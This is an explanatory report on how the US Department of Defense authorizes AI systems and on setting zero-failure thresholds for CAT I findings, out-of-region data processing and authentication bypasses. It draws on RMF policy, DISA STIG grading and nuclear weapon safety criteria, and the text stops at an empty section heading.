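# Zero-Tolerance Security Metrics for Military AI: Which Failure Counts Must Be Zero, and How That Is Decided

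## How the US military decides that an AI system is secure enough to use

A zero-tolerance security metric is a count of security failures that has to stay at zero. Most measures of computer security allow some failure. For example, a service can go down for a few minutes a month, and minor weaknesses can wait for the next round of repairs. Under a zero-tolerance metric, a single login that bypasses the identity check, or a single file that a server processes in the wrong country, triggers a response that the organisation chose beforehand, such as investigating the failure or switching the system off.

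Most of the public rules that bear on such limits for military artificial intelligence (AI) come from the US Department of Defense, which has also been called the Department of War (DoW) since September 2025 and uses both names in its documents. Under the department's general approach to security, a named official assesses the risk that remains in a system after the engineers have done their work and decides whether the department can accept it, so the approach does not aim for zero risk.

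The Department of Defense's Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), sets the rules for deciding whether an AI system is secure enough to use. The rules apply to every system with digital capabilities, including weapons, and no system may begin operating without a valid authorization. The Department of War (2025) has announced a newer framework, but as of April 2026, CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, a public list of changes to the department's security policies, listed no replacement for the instruction.

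### From a proposal to a running system

Suppose a logistics command wants an assistant built on a large language model to answer supply clerks' questions, such as how many truck tyres a depot holds or why a shipment is late. The assistant would search the supply records and draft a reply. It would run in a government cloud, on servers that a commercial provider reserves for government customers. The records are unclassified, but some are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government must still protect. This assistant is hypothetical but realistic. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it approves for unclassified work.

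The instruction divides the work into seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

During preparation, the head of the organisation states how much risk it is willing to accept. The system owner, who is responsible for the assistant, lists the kinds of information it will handle. The authorizing official (AO), the government official who will later decide whether the system's security risk is acceptable, sets the authorization boundary, which is the set of machines, software and connections that the decision will cover.

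Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), the infrastructure around a language model (the servers, the network, and the software that checks who is making a request) needs authorization, but the model doesn't need a separate one. The model instead goes through a lighter procedure called Assess Only, and the team adds the resulting evidence, such as test results and change records, to the infrastructure's file.

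Next the owner categorizes the assistant by asking how much harm would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014, amended 2019), a companion instruction, ranks any system that processes CUI at least "moderate" for confidentiality, so the owner cannot rate the assistant low even if records about tyres seem unimportant. The owner has more discretion over integrity and availability. A wrong stock figure could send trucks to an empty depot, and an outage would do far more harm during a deployment than at a quiet time. The AI guide also advises teams to re-examine a system's outputs later and ask whether the category still fits. That matters for a tool whose purpose is to combine records, since a hundred routine shipment notices may together reveal where a unit is going.

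The category determines a starting set of controls, which are safeguards such as encryption, access rules and logging. The team adds and removes controls to suit the system, writes the result into a security plan, and submits it to the AO for approval. For the assistant, the plan would cover things such as how staff prove their identity, which cloud region holds the data, and what the logs record. Acquisition programmes must also develop their evaluation metrics at the beginning of development, so a programme that wants to forbid some kind of failure outright has to decide that before anyone knows how hard the limit will be to meet.

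The engineers then build the system, and much of their security work is configuring settings. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which list required settings for particular products. STIGs are meant to harden systems that might otherwise be vulnerable to attack, according to DISA's *Vendor STIG Process Guide* (2025). The cloud provider supplies another part of the security. FedRAMP, a government-wide scheme for vetting commercial cloud services, is enough for public information. For controlled unclassified information, the provider must add department-specific controls to reach what the department calls Impact Level 4. DISA can issue a provisional authorization for such a service, and the assistant's authorizing official can build on it instead of examining the provider's data centres.

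Next, an assessor with enough independence from the builders tests whether the controls work. If scans find high or critical problems, the administrators go back to hardening the infrastructure, and the AI team then retests the model, because repairs to the servers can disrupt the software running on them. Remaining weaknesses go into a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a tracked list with an owner and a repair date for each. A listed weakness is still unrepaired, and the listing alone does not show that anyone with authority has accepted it.

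### What the authorizing official signs

The AO receives the security plan, the assessment report, every POA&M, and the decision document. The AO can grant an authorization to operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, permit testing only, or refuse. An ATO is formal permission to run the system within its boundary and on the terms in the decision document. An ATO for the assistant might let two thousand clerks use it with CUI, provided that the administrators close three open findings within ninety days.

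So a system with an ATO usually has known weaknesses. The ATO means that an identifiable person has reviewed them and is accountable for running the system anyway. It is little evidence of whether the assistant gives good answers, because under the AI guide AOs are not responsible for the model's performance, although performance figures should inform their judgement of risk.

Because the decision rests with one person, the Department of Defense's 2022 instruction sets conditions on it. The AO must be government personnel, so a contractor cannot authorize its own product. The AO may delegate other tasks to a representative, but not the decision. AOs should come from the senior leadership of the organisations that own the mission, and not only from the information technology offices, so that whoever weighs the security risk also faces the consequences of going without the system. If the risk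 is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military service or agency concerned must record agreement or disagreement before the AO issues the ATO. If engineers have not fully mitigated a risk, the AO tells the operators how it could affect them. A risk acceptance is a documented decision to run a system despite a known weakness, made by someone with the authority to do so.

The AO can downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time. Programme managers oversee reviews and tests at least once a year, and the AI guide adds vulnerability scans whenever a team installs a new model. A new model does not usually require a new authorization, but the team must check that it brings no unacceptable risk, and the AO makes the final decision. The thoroughness of that check matters a lot for an assistant whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months.

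### Metrics, thresholds and gates

Nothing described so far requires a number to be zero. Distinguishing some terms that people in security offices often conflate helps show where zeros are required.

A metric is a quantity measured in a stated way, such as the number of open findings on the first of each month. A threshold is the value at which the metric stops being acceptable. A gate is a condition that a system must meet to be fielded or kept running, whatever its other scores. A threshold can exist without a gate. For example, a help desk may aim to answer within an hour but stay open even if it takes two. A gate also doesn't have to require a count of zero. A programme could refuse to field any assistant with less than 99% uptime in trials.

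A zero threshold is a rule that a stated kind of failure may occur no times in a stated period or test, so that a single one triggers a stated response. It is the measured form of a rule with no exceptions. Take the rule "all data must stay in the approved region". One counterexample breaks it, so the way to measure compliance is to count counterexamples:

out-of-region processing events = 0

An out-of-region processing event is one occasion on which someone stores protected data, or computes on it, outside the approved places. The sentence and the equation forbid the same thing, but to use the equation a programme must decide what the sentence leaves open: what makes one event, over what period to count, and who counts. The count covers only what the logs capture, even though the rule covers all data, so a zero may mean that nothing left the region or that nobody was checking. The amount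 of checking behind a zero is its exposure, meaning the number of tests, requests or days over which failures could have occurred and been detected.

A requirement stated as a rate allows some failures. A 99.9% uptime requirement allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a thirty-day month, which is probably fine for a tool that answers questions about tyres. The same rate seems strange for data location. If the tool handles 50,000 requests a day, a 99.9% in-region requirement allows 50 requests a day to be sent outside the permitted region.

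A weighted score goes further and lets success in one area offset failure in another. For example, the logistics command might give patching a weight of 0.5, staff training 0.3 and login protection 0.2, and set the pass mark at 85 out of 100. If the assistant gets 98 for patching, 95 for training and 40 for login protection, its total is 49 + 28.5 + 8 = 85.5, and it passes. If the command made login protection a gate with its own minimum mark, the assistant would have to meet that minimum regardless of its other marks.

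The department uses summary measures, and the 2019 amendment to the *Cybersecurity* instruction made scorecard reporting mandatory. But under the 2022 instruction, when a programme acquires a system, the system's risk designation must match the most severe threat to any single component, rather than an average across components. A well-patched server therefore does not offset a broken login page.

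### Three counts and where they come from

From here on, the main examples are three zero thresholds, which apply to the numbers of unaccepted CAT I findings, out-of-region processing events and authentication bypasses. A CAT I finding is a failed requirement of the highest severity, whose exploitation would directly and immediately cause loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. An authentication bypass occurs when someone reaches a protected function without the proof of identity that the system is meant to require.

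No public department document appears to list these three together. They seem to have been chosen for a particular programme or contract, based on rules that are not equally binding.

Among zero-tolerance metrics, authentication bypass has the clearest basis in official policy. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* instruction requires strong identification and authentication on the department's systems and the elimination of anonymity. A bypass violates that policy, although the instruction's policy statement doesn't specify an allowable number of bypasses or a testing period.

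DISA sets the required settings and severity grades for CAT I findings. The requirement that no CAT I finding stay both open and unaccepted follows fairly closely from the AI guide. Under the guide, if the team cannot fix a high or critical finding before deployment, the AO either refuses authorization or justifies the deployment in a POA&M that notes the remaining risk. An unaccepted finding is one that nobody has fixed and that no valid risk acceptance covers. Signing a valid risk acceptance therefore lowers the count just as a repair does, so a system can meet the zero threshold with several serious weaknesses still in it.

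The region count depends most on local choices. Department rules limit where certain work may go. For instance, a software instruction that took effect in September 2026 bars staff from entering non-public code or configuration scripts into generative AI services that are outside the department's own systems or not approved for its personnel (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026). But someone still has to specify which cloud region is approved for the logistics assistant, and whether a backup copy or an error log counts as protected data.

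In all three cases, then, the programme supplies the counting rule and the response to a failure, even where the underlying prohibition is official.

### How far the AI guide binds anyone

The second version of the tailoring guide, dated 14 July 2025, is the Department of Defense's most direct treatment of security authorization for AI. It offers guidance and best practice, and any binding requirements it repeats come from the policies it cites, mainly the 2022 instruction. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, and each organisation can set its own risk tolerance within the department's wider policies. The guide states that there is currently "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient. Teams should therefore find out from their authorizing official (AO) exactly what each control gate must validate before a model moves to the next phase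 of its life cycle.

Organisations may tailor the controls, but they may not accept "unmanageable risks" or skip steps in the process. An AO may still deploy a system with a high finding open, given a written justification, so a high rating alone does not make a risk unmanageable, and the guide does not set a zero threshold for serious weaknesses. A system that has skipped steps can also operate, but it must have a POA&M that records the deficiencies and an ATO with conditions. The limit seems intended as a warning to AOs not to take their discretion too far, and a programme that wants a firm number has to set its own.

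Other official work also does not specify the numbers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin et al., 2025), a proposal largely from the department's AI office, assumes that nobody can establish that a system is entirely risk-free. It includes approval gates but prescribes no acceptable level of risk for any particular system. Under the September 2026 software instruction, as Harper describes it, the services and agencies work out the risk requirements for each use of AI, check before deployment that performance benchmarks and risk remediation are sufficient, and keep monitoring the benchmarks afterwards.

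Two commands could therefore run the same logistics assistant, one with a zero threshold for out-of-region events and the other without, and both could comply. But a command with a zero threshold may not always be able to enforce it. The DoD Information Security Risk Management Committee can accept risk for systems used across the whole department. Once it has, the 2022 instruction bars the organisation receiving the system from refusing to deploy it.

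## The case for allowing no failures at all

A command that sets one of these counts at zero commits itself to act on a single failure, however minor it turns out to be. The argument for making that commitment has five premises:

1. One event can cause the whole loss.
2. An adversary looks for the failure and repeats it, so the number of past failures does not limit the number of future ones.
3. Nobody can undo the loss.
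4. Engineers can prevent the failure by design.
5. If a rule permits some failures, people use up the permitted number.

The conclusion is that the rule should permit none.

The argument works only if all of its premises hold. A single meteorite could destroy a data centre beyond repair, but a limit of zero meteorites would be pointless because engineers cannot prevent them. The premises also apply more strongly to some of the three counts than to others, so a programme may have good reason to forbid every authentication bypass but a much weaker reason to forbid every out-of-region processing event.

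### One event can cause the whole loss

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a single low-voltage switch in its "safe" position kept the firing signal from the explosives. Engineers later found that other bombs had flown with that switch enabled, because of shorted wires or human error. If the switch had been enabled over Goldsboro, no number of earlier safe flights would have made up for the result.

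An authentication bypass can do comparable damage to an information system if it reaches an administrator's account. An intruder with that access can copy the whole database, create new accounts and turn off the logs. A bypass that only reveals one depot's opening hours does much less damage, although both count equally as failures.

A CAT I finding is a weakness that someone must still exploit before any harm occurs. In that respect, an open finding is like one of the three failed mechanisms at Goldsboro. By definition, though, exploiting it would directly and immediately cause a loss, so there may be few other safeguards.

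Out-of-region processing events vary the most. One could be a nightly job that copies the entire supply database to a server abroad, and another could be an error message that contains a single part number. The premise is false for the error message. A programme that relies on it would do better to count only events in which readable, protected data leaves the region.

### An adversary repeats what works

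Engineers can often predict accidental failures from earlier ones. If 2% of a data centre's disks failed last year, about 2% will probably fail this year, because nobody is choosing which disks break. Past failures are a less reliable guide to attacks on a login flaw, which may go unnoticed for twelve months before someone finds it and uses it ten thousand times in a night.

A good record can mislead even without an adversary. In the late 1960s, a safety group at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapon laboratories, asked whether bombs that had survived past crashes and fires would survive future ones. According to Weaver, the group concluded that there had been too few accidents for useful statistics and too wide a range of possible accidents. The engineers then tested components in accident conditions. Circuit boards melted and shorted to other parts of the weapon, and impacts or stray electrical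 signals could force switches closed. An attacker makes the problem harder by choosing the conditions.

The premise fits authentication bypasses best. It also fits CAT I findings fairly well, because DISA publishes many of the required settings and an attacker can search for servers that deviate from them. Out-of-region events probably come more often from mistakes, such as a backup job with the wrong destination. That job will also repeat its failure every night, but at a steady rate that administrators can measure.

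However, if the number of past failures does not limit future ones, that is also true when the number is zero. A year with no bypasses may only mean that no capable attacker tried. The premise better supports acting quickly after the first known bypass, before the attacker can use it again.

### What a high compliance rate hides

Suppose that a service handles 10 million requests a month and its contract requires 99.999% of them to comply with the access rules. The contract then allows

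10,000,000 × (1 − 0.99999) = 100 violations a month,

which is more than three a day.

The 99.999% figure sounds strict because it compares violations with all the harmless traffic, the volume of which does not affect how much an attacker gains. An attacker who uses one flaw 90 times and takes 500 records each time gets 45,000 records, and the service still passes with 99.9991% compliance.

A percentage limit also permits more violations as traffic grows. If traffic doubles to 20 million requests, the same percentage allows 200 violations, although the data is just as sensitive. A team could even raise its compliance rate by adding automated health checks that always succeed. Tightening the percentage helps only up to a point. At 10 million requests a month, 99.99999% allows one violation, and a programme that wants a limit that tight might as well set a number of violations instead.

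### Nobody can undo the loss

Administrators can stop most of the harm from an outage by restoring the service, but the owner of disclosed data cannot check whether every copy is gone. A recipient may promise to delete a file and still keep it.

Radioactive contamination is easier to reverse in this respect, because crews can physically remove contaminated material. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes two bomber crashes that scattered nuclear material, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule Air Base in Greenland in 1968. Over months of work, cleanup crews removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation from Palomares and 237,000 cubic feet of ice, snow, water and debris from Thule. Environmental samples at Thule then showed normal readings.

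Whether the harm from an authentication bypass can be undone depends on what the intruder does. If the intruder reads a document, the disclosure is permanent. If the intruder changes a stock figure, administrators can restore the correct one from a backup, provided they notice before trucks leave for an empty depot. An administrator can fully reverse an open CAT I finding by changing the setting, as long as no one has exploited it yet.

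An out-of-region event may also do no lasting harm. If an encrypted file spends an hour on the same provider's server in another country and nobody there has the key, the command has broken its rule but disclosed nothing. The harm is greater if a foreign company or government obtains a readable copy. It also depends on how long the information stays valuable. A convoy's route loses most of its value once the convoy arrives, while a radar's design may stay valuable for decades.

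### Engineers can prevent the failure by design

After the Sandia tests, the weapon laboratories adopted a design that does not depend on predicting each accident. A barrier encloses the parts that can set off a detonation and keeps stray electrical energy away from them. Power can cross the barrier only through a switch called a strong link, which requires a complex pattern of signals that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. An incorrect pattern locks the switch in its safe position. If a fire weakens the barrier, a component needed for detonation, called a weak link, fails first and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, explains that safety concerns how things fail and relies mostly on passive protection, which works without anyone intervening.

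Software engineers can similarly give a storage service no network route out of the approved region, and keep the decryption keys inside the region so that a copy that leaves it is unreadable. They can also make a login page refuse everyone when the service that checks identities stops responding.

This premise is strongest for CAT I findings, because each refers to a known requirement. A script can apply many of the settings before a server goes into use. However, some settings may break software that the mission needs, which is one reason risk acceptances exist. Engineers can also block the data routes they know about, but a cloud provider's diagnostic tools may create others.

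Authentication bypasses are the hardest of the three to design out, since many come from flaws that nobody has noticed. AI may make this worse. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, give attackers new ways into military systems, partly through the commercial supply chain. (A model's wrong answers are a separate problem, and no configuration setting rules them out.)

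Prevention can also interfere with the system's purpose. When Sandia's engineers wanted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that an additional part could stop a warhead from working when it was needed. A login page that refuses everyone during a fault likewise blocks a clerk with an urgent order. A good design also takes time to reach the field. Weaver notes that only half of the weapons in the US stockpile had the new safety design in 1990, more than two decades after engineers first recommended it.

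### People use up what a rule permits

If a rule allows five open CAT I findings, a team has little reason to get below five. It will probably fix the easy ones and leave the five hardest open. Software teams sometimes do this deliberately with downtime, using an "error budget" that lets a team whose service has been reliable use its remaining permitted downtime for riskier changes. That is sensible for outages, but a team that did the same with disclosures of protected data would be planning to disclose some.

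The security researcher Donn Parker made a related complaint, that justifying security by risk reduction "makes it too easy to accept security vulnerabilities in exchange for other benefits" (quoted in Chuvakin, 2009, *Donn Parker's "Risks of Risk-Based Security" Summarized*). His complaint supports the premise only indirectly, because it concerns how readily managers accept weaknesses and does not show that a numerical allowance causes more failures.

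The concern that teams will use up any allowance also applies to the zero threshold for unaccepted CAT I findings, where signed risk acceptances can become the allowance. With region events, a team might leave a misdirected backup job running because the monthly total is still within the limit. A team seems less likely to knowingly use up an allowance of authentication bypasses, although it might put off investigating the first few.

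The argument for allowing no failures is strongest for bypasses that expose sensitive data or administrative functions, even though these are the hardest failures to prevent. For CAT I findings, the argument rests mainly on how easy they are to prevent. For region events, it depends heavily on what the programme chooses to count.

### Even nuclear weapon safety has a permitted probability

The strongest objection to allowing no failures is that no real system has zero risk, and the US government does not demand zero risk even of nuclear weapons. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but Rowan points out in *A Perfect Record* that nobody can eliminate the possibility.

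Military planners began looking early on for an acceptable risk of accidental nuclear detonation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 Sandia report that built on a 1955 Army study of "acceptable military risks" from such detonations. One early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. According to Weaver, it recommended that the annual probability of an accidental explosion be at most 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

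By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating these probabilities in incompatible ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, resolved these differences in a letter of 14 March 1968. The limits in the letter became known as the Walske criteria, and Wolfgang reproduces them.

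The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), amended in 2021, confirms both of Walske's main figures, which are the first two in the table. It gives these limits for warheads:

| Circumstances | Maximum probability of an unintended nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation before launch | 1 in 1 billion per warhead lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions before launch | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
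| Conventional explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in 1 million |
| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |

The row about conventional explosive concerns a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The other limits cover detonations caused by component malfunctions.

These probabilities are tiny but not zero. If a country had 5,000 warheads that each exactly met the limit for normal conditions, the chance of at least one detonating during its lifetime would be about one in 200,000. The manual also states that the protective measures give no "absolute assurance". A safety study group may draft rules that let operations continue with an identified vulnerability, much as an authorizing official (AO) may accept a CAT I finding. If the department can tolerate a small probability of a nuclear explosion, it seems odd to allow no failures in an assistant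 that answers questions about truck tyres.

Nobody established the one-in-a-million figure by waiting for failures. Wolfgang explains that testing to that level would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons themselves. Engineers instead combine safety subsystems. If two subsystems each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times:

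1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The calculation is only as accurate as its assumption of independence. Suppose an AI service has two login checks that both trust the same identity server. If an attacker who controls that server can defeat both checks at once, the second adds almost no protection.

### A zero threshold as a rule for responding

A defender of zero thresholds can reply that critics who raise this objection confuse a count with a probability. A zero threshold commits an organisation to a set response if a failure occurs, without implying that failure is impossible. A command might estimate a 5% chance of an authentication bypass on each system each year and still require the affected login route to be closed after a single bypass until engineers have investigated the incident. If it runs 20 such systems, it should expect about one investigation a year and have staff ready for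 it.

Nuclear policy combines absolute rules with probabilities in this way. The Department of Defense's handbook chapter sets an absolute aim, that a weapon must detonate when the president authorizes it and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason". It then gives the Walske limits, which are probabilities that engineers can design to. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2020), staff may not begin an operation with a nuclear explosive until evaluators have completed a safety evaluation and every finding that the operation fails a safety standard is closed. That amounts to a limit of zero open findings of this kind, which is consistent with a non-zero probability of an accident.

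A rule written in advance can force a decision sooner, as the history of airborne alert shows. During the 1960s the United States kept bombers with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. The Palomares crash scattered nuclear material in 1966, but the flights continued until the day after the Thule crash two years later. A zero threshold for such releases, with suspension of the flights as its response, would have forced the decision in 1966.

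The reply works well for a system already in operation. It is less convincing when the threshold is used to decide whether to field a system, because that decision depends on how likely future failures are, and a test with no failures can at best put an upper limit on that likelihood. The reply also doesn't explain why the threshold should be zero. If the number only triggers a response, a command could investigate after three events instead of one. Justifying action after the first event still requires the premises about severe, repeatable and permanent loss. For a stray error message containing one part number, those premises might support an investigation but hardly a shutdown.

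A strict system of rules can still allow exceptions. The Department of Defense's nuclear manual permits personnel to depart from most safety rules in an emergency. Even then, they may not release US weapons to allied forces or use them without a valid order. An AI programme could likewise set a few absolute limits, such as a ban on bypassing an administrator's login, and let officials use their judgement on lesser failures, such as minor data-location errors.

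### Fixed limits and case-by-case judgement

The wider dispute is whether the military should fix its limits in advance or let an official weigh each case. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that policymakers must preserve established military standards and risk thresholds when they adopt AI. They trace those thresholds to the Cold War, when the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped to develop formal risk analysis. Starr believed that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both and use the idea of an arms race with China to justify lower standards.

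People who argue for allowing no failures are often closer to arguing that the limit should not be loosened. One of their examples is the scale of Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to state how reliably a safety function must work. The strictest level allows the function to fail on between 0.001% and 0.01% of the occasions when it has to act, which would mean 100 to 1,000 failures in 10 million logins. The scale suits an emergency shutdown valve that may have to act once a year, but is a poor fit for a login page that acts millions of times and faces attackers who can repeat a successful method.

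Khlaaf and West's argument is also hard to apply to the three counts. There are established thresholds for deaths and physical accidents, but the department has no public numerical limit for authentication bypasses or out-of-region events that AI programmes could be said to loosen. Khlaaf and West give a good reason not to let a supplier choose its own limit, but they do not say what the limit should be.

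The security writer Bruce Schneier defends the risk-based approach in *Does Risk Management Make Sense?* (2008), describing it as balancing the costs and benefits of any security decision and spending different amounts on different risks. The Department of Defense's 2022 instruction applies the same reasoning when it leaves the decision to the AO, and it makes managing and reducing cybersecurity risk part of each AO's annual performance evaluation. A fixed count treats two findings with the same severity grade alike, but an official can therefore distinguish one on a server that any clerk can reach from one on a machine in a locked room with no network connection.

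Critics doubt that officials know enough to do this weighing well. Security specialist Adam Shostack argues, as SC Media reports, that the profession gives risk special status because it believes the approach works, although even people who wrote books on measuring risk knew they lacked definite numbers. This is a serious problem for rare attacks, where the AO may have to compare a visible delay with a harm whose probability nobody knows. But it does not follow that every limit should be zero. Schneier's method can also lead to a zero threshold, when one failure would be disastrous and preventing it requires little sacrifice.

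Current policy makes the choice more urgent. The Department of War's new AI strategy is dated 9 January 2026, and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on it on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers to testing and to authority to operate as "operational risks". The strategy, as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, tells commanders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department now measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability.

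The statement about imperfect alignment does not set a new limit for data leaks or login failures. It could still change case-by-case decisions, because an AO who gives more weight to delay may approve a system that the same AO would have refused a year earlier with the same weaknesses. A fixed limit protects against that pressure, but it also prevents the AO from making an exception when a delay would put troops in danger. Whether the delay would do more harm than the failure depends on the mission.

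The limit on unaccepted CAT I findings combines a fixed number with the AO's judgement, so it is a compromise between the two approaches. How much protection it gives depends on who may sign a risk acceptance, what evidence they need and how soon the acceptance expires.

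## High-severity configuration findings: how they are graded, counted and accepted

DISA decides which settings to require and how severe each failure is. A reviewer then checks those settings on a particular machine, and an official may have to decide whether to accept a failure. Any of the three can change the number of unaccepted CAT I findings, even if the machine's settings stay the same.

### How a general requirement becomes a setting

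DISA starts from a security requirements guide (SRG), which sets out requirements for a class of technology, such as operating systems or databases. These requirements are based on a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A STIG applies the SRG to one product. For example, an SRG might require operating systems to protect audit records from unauthorized deletion. The STIG for one version of Linux would name the files that hold those records, the permissions they need and the command that checks those permissions.

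Under DISA's *Vendor STIG Process* (2025), vendors can draft a STIG for their own product. The vendor receives a template of SRG requirements and sorts them into four groups: those that administrators can configure the product to meet, those it always meets, those it cannot meet, and those that do not apply. For each configurable requirement, the vendor writes a check, which states what result counts as a finding, and a fix. In one of DISA's samples, an administrator runs a command that looks for Bluetooth components, and any output is a finding unless the machine needs Bluetooth for approved devices. A specialist tests the checks and fixes on the product before DISA's own authorizing official approves the STIG.

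DISA's public STIGs contain only the configurable requirements. They leave out those the product has no technical means of meeting, though AOs can request them. Suppose the logistics assistant's database cannot encrypt its backups, and the SRG treats this as a severe failure. A scan against the public STIG would not report it, so the CAT I count could still be zero. To include such gaps in its count, a programme has to request DISA's list and add them by hand.

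### The three grades

DISA grades each requirement by how directly harm would follow from a failure.

| Grade | Definition | A rule with that grade |
|---|---|---|
| CAT I | Exploiting the weakness will directly and immediately cause loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity | Oracle Linux 8 must be a release that the vendor still supports |
| CAT II | Exploiting the weakness could cause such a loss | The computer's physical security must meet DISA's requirements (Windows Vista) |
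| CAT III | The weakness makes the protections against such a loss less effective | Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 must limit each account to ten simultaneous sessions |

Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, lists the Oracle rule on its reference page *DISA Severity Level 1* and the Vista rule on *DISA Severity Level 2*. An operating system without vendor support gets no more security fixes, so attackers can use any flaw discovered later. Unlimited sessions make a stolen account more useful to the thief, but they do not let anyone in.

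The definitions leave out how likely an attack is and how much the information is worth. Tenable's CAT I list also includes a rule for Ubuntu 22.04 that disables the Ctrl-Alt-Delete key combination, because someone at the console could otherwise restart the server. A restart is an immediate loss of availability, so the grade follows from the definition. For a server in a guarded data centre, the restart risk matters much less than an unencrypted connection that carries supply records, but each adds one to the count.

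The grade of a rule can also change. According to STIG Sanctum's *Q2 2026 Release Notes* (2026), from a supplier of STIG software, DISA's April 2026 update for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 raised several rules to CAT I and lowered the grade of another. The raised rules require government-approved encryption for services such as remote login. A server that failed one of them in March could therefore gain a CAT I finding in April with the same settings. DISA updates its STIGs every quarter, so a programme needs to specify which release it counts against and how soon its teams must adopt a new one.

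### From a scan result to a status

Administrators check most settings with a scanner, which compares a machine with the STIG and produces a file of results. A person has to check what the scanner can't, such as whether the Vista machine is behind a locked door.

DISA's *STIG Viewer 3.x User Guide* (2026) explains how reviewers combine the two kinds of check in DISA's own checklist program. A reviewer loads the STIGs for a machine, imports the scan results and fills in the rest by hand. Each rule has one of four statuses:

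- **Open:** the machine fails the rule.
- **Not a Finding:** the machine passes.
- **Not Applicable:** the rule concerns something that the machine does not have or do.
- **Not Reviewed:** nobody has recorded a result.

Scanners can report false positives. For example, a scanner may report a failure because it checks only the main configuration file for an encryption setting, when the administrators have put it in a second file that the server also reads. The reviewer confirms that the setting is in force and changes the status to Not a Finding. The reviewer should record the evidence so that a later assessor can check it.

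Not Reviewed is the status most likely to make a zero count misleading. Suppose a STIG has 30 CAT I rules, the scanner can check 22 of them, and nobody reviews the other eight. If all 22 pass, the checklist has no open CAT I findings, but more than a quarter of the rules have no result. Reporting "zero open, eight not reviewed" would be more honest than reporting "zero". Rules can also lack results after a routine update, because the program leaves out scan results for an older revision of a rule unless the reviewer chooses to include them.

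Reviewers can also change a finding's grade. The software requires them to give a reason and marks the changed grade with an asterisk, but DISA's guide doesn't describe a step in which an AO approves the change. Lowering a finding from CAT I to CAT II therefore removes it from the CAT I count even if nobody has fixed it or accepted the risk. The reviewer may have a good reason, such as a firewall that blocks the vulnerable service. But to keep the count dependable, a programme should use DISA's original grade or require the AO to approve every reduction.

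The program also calculates an overall score from each rule's status and weight, but a system with a good score can still have an open CAT I finding.

### Fixing, mitigating, planning and accepting

The simplest way to deal with an open finding is to fix it. An administrator applies the fix given in the STIG, rescans the machine and changes the status to Not a Finding.

If the fix would break something, the team can mitigate the weakness, reducing the risk even though the machine still fails the rule. For example, administrators might restrict an outdated connection to two known machines. DISA tells vendors that mitigations "do not eliminate the need for the requirement". A mitigated finding therefore stays open, and it counts until someone with authority accepts the remaining risk.

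Entering the finding in the POA&M does not reduce the count either, since a team can write the entry without anyone's permission. An AO who deploys a system with a serious finding also records the justification there, so an auditor has to check whether an entry includes the AO's decision. Counting entries would not measure open findings, at least under the department's earlier rules, which required teams to keep an entry after fixing the weakness.

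A valid risk acceptance does take a finding out of the count. To check whether an acceptance is valid, an auditor needs to know:

- which rule and which machines it covers
- who signed it, and whether that person had the authority
- why the team cannot fix the weakness yet
- what mitigations the decision relies on
- when it expires.

The 2022 instruction does not limit how long an acceptance can last, so the programme has to set a limit. There are also requirements an AO cannot waive, such as those set by law.

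The metric counts only unaccepted findings because a count of all open findings would rarely stay at zero. Large systems often depend on old components that cannot meet a current rule. If every open finding counted, a command would be in breach for months, and its staff would probably learn to ignore the breach or grade findings less severely. A count of unaccepted findings can reach zero and stay there, and a rise means that a serious weakness needs a decision.

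The metric measures decisions better than it measures security, because an adversary can exploit an accepted weakness as easily as an unaccepted one. A command should therefore report the number of accepted findings and the age of the oldest next to the metric.

### Twelve results on the logistics assistant

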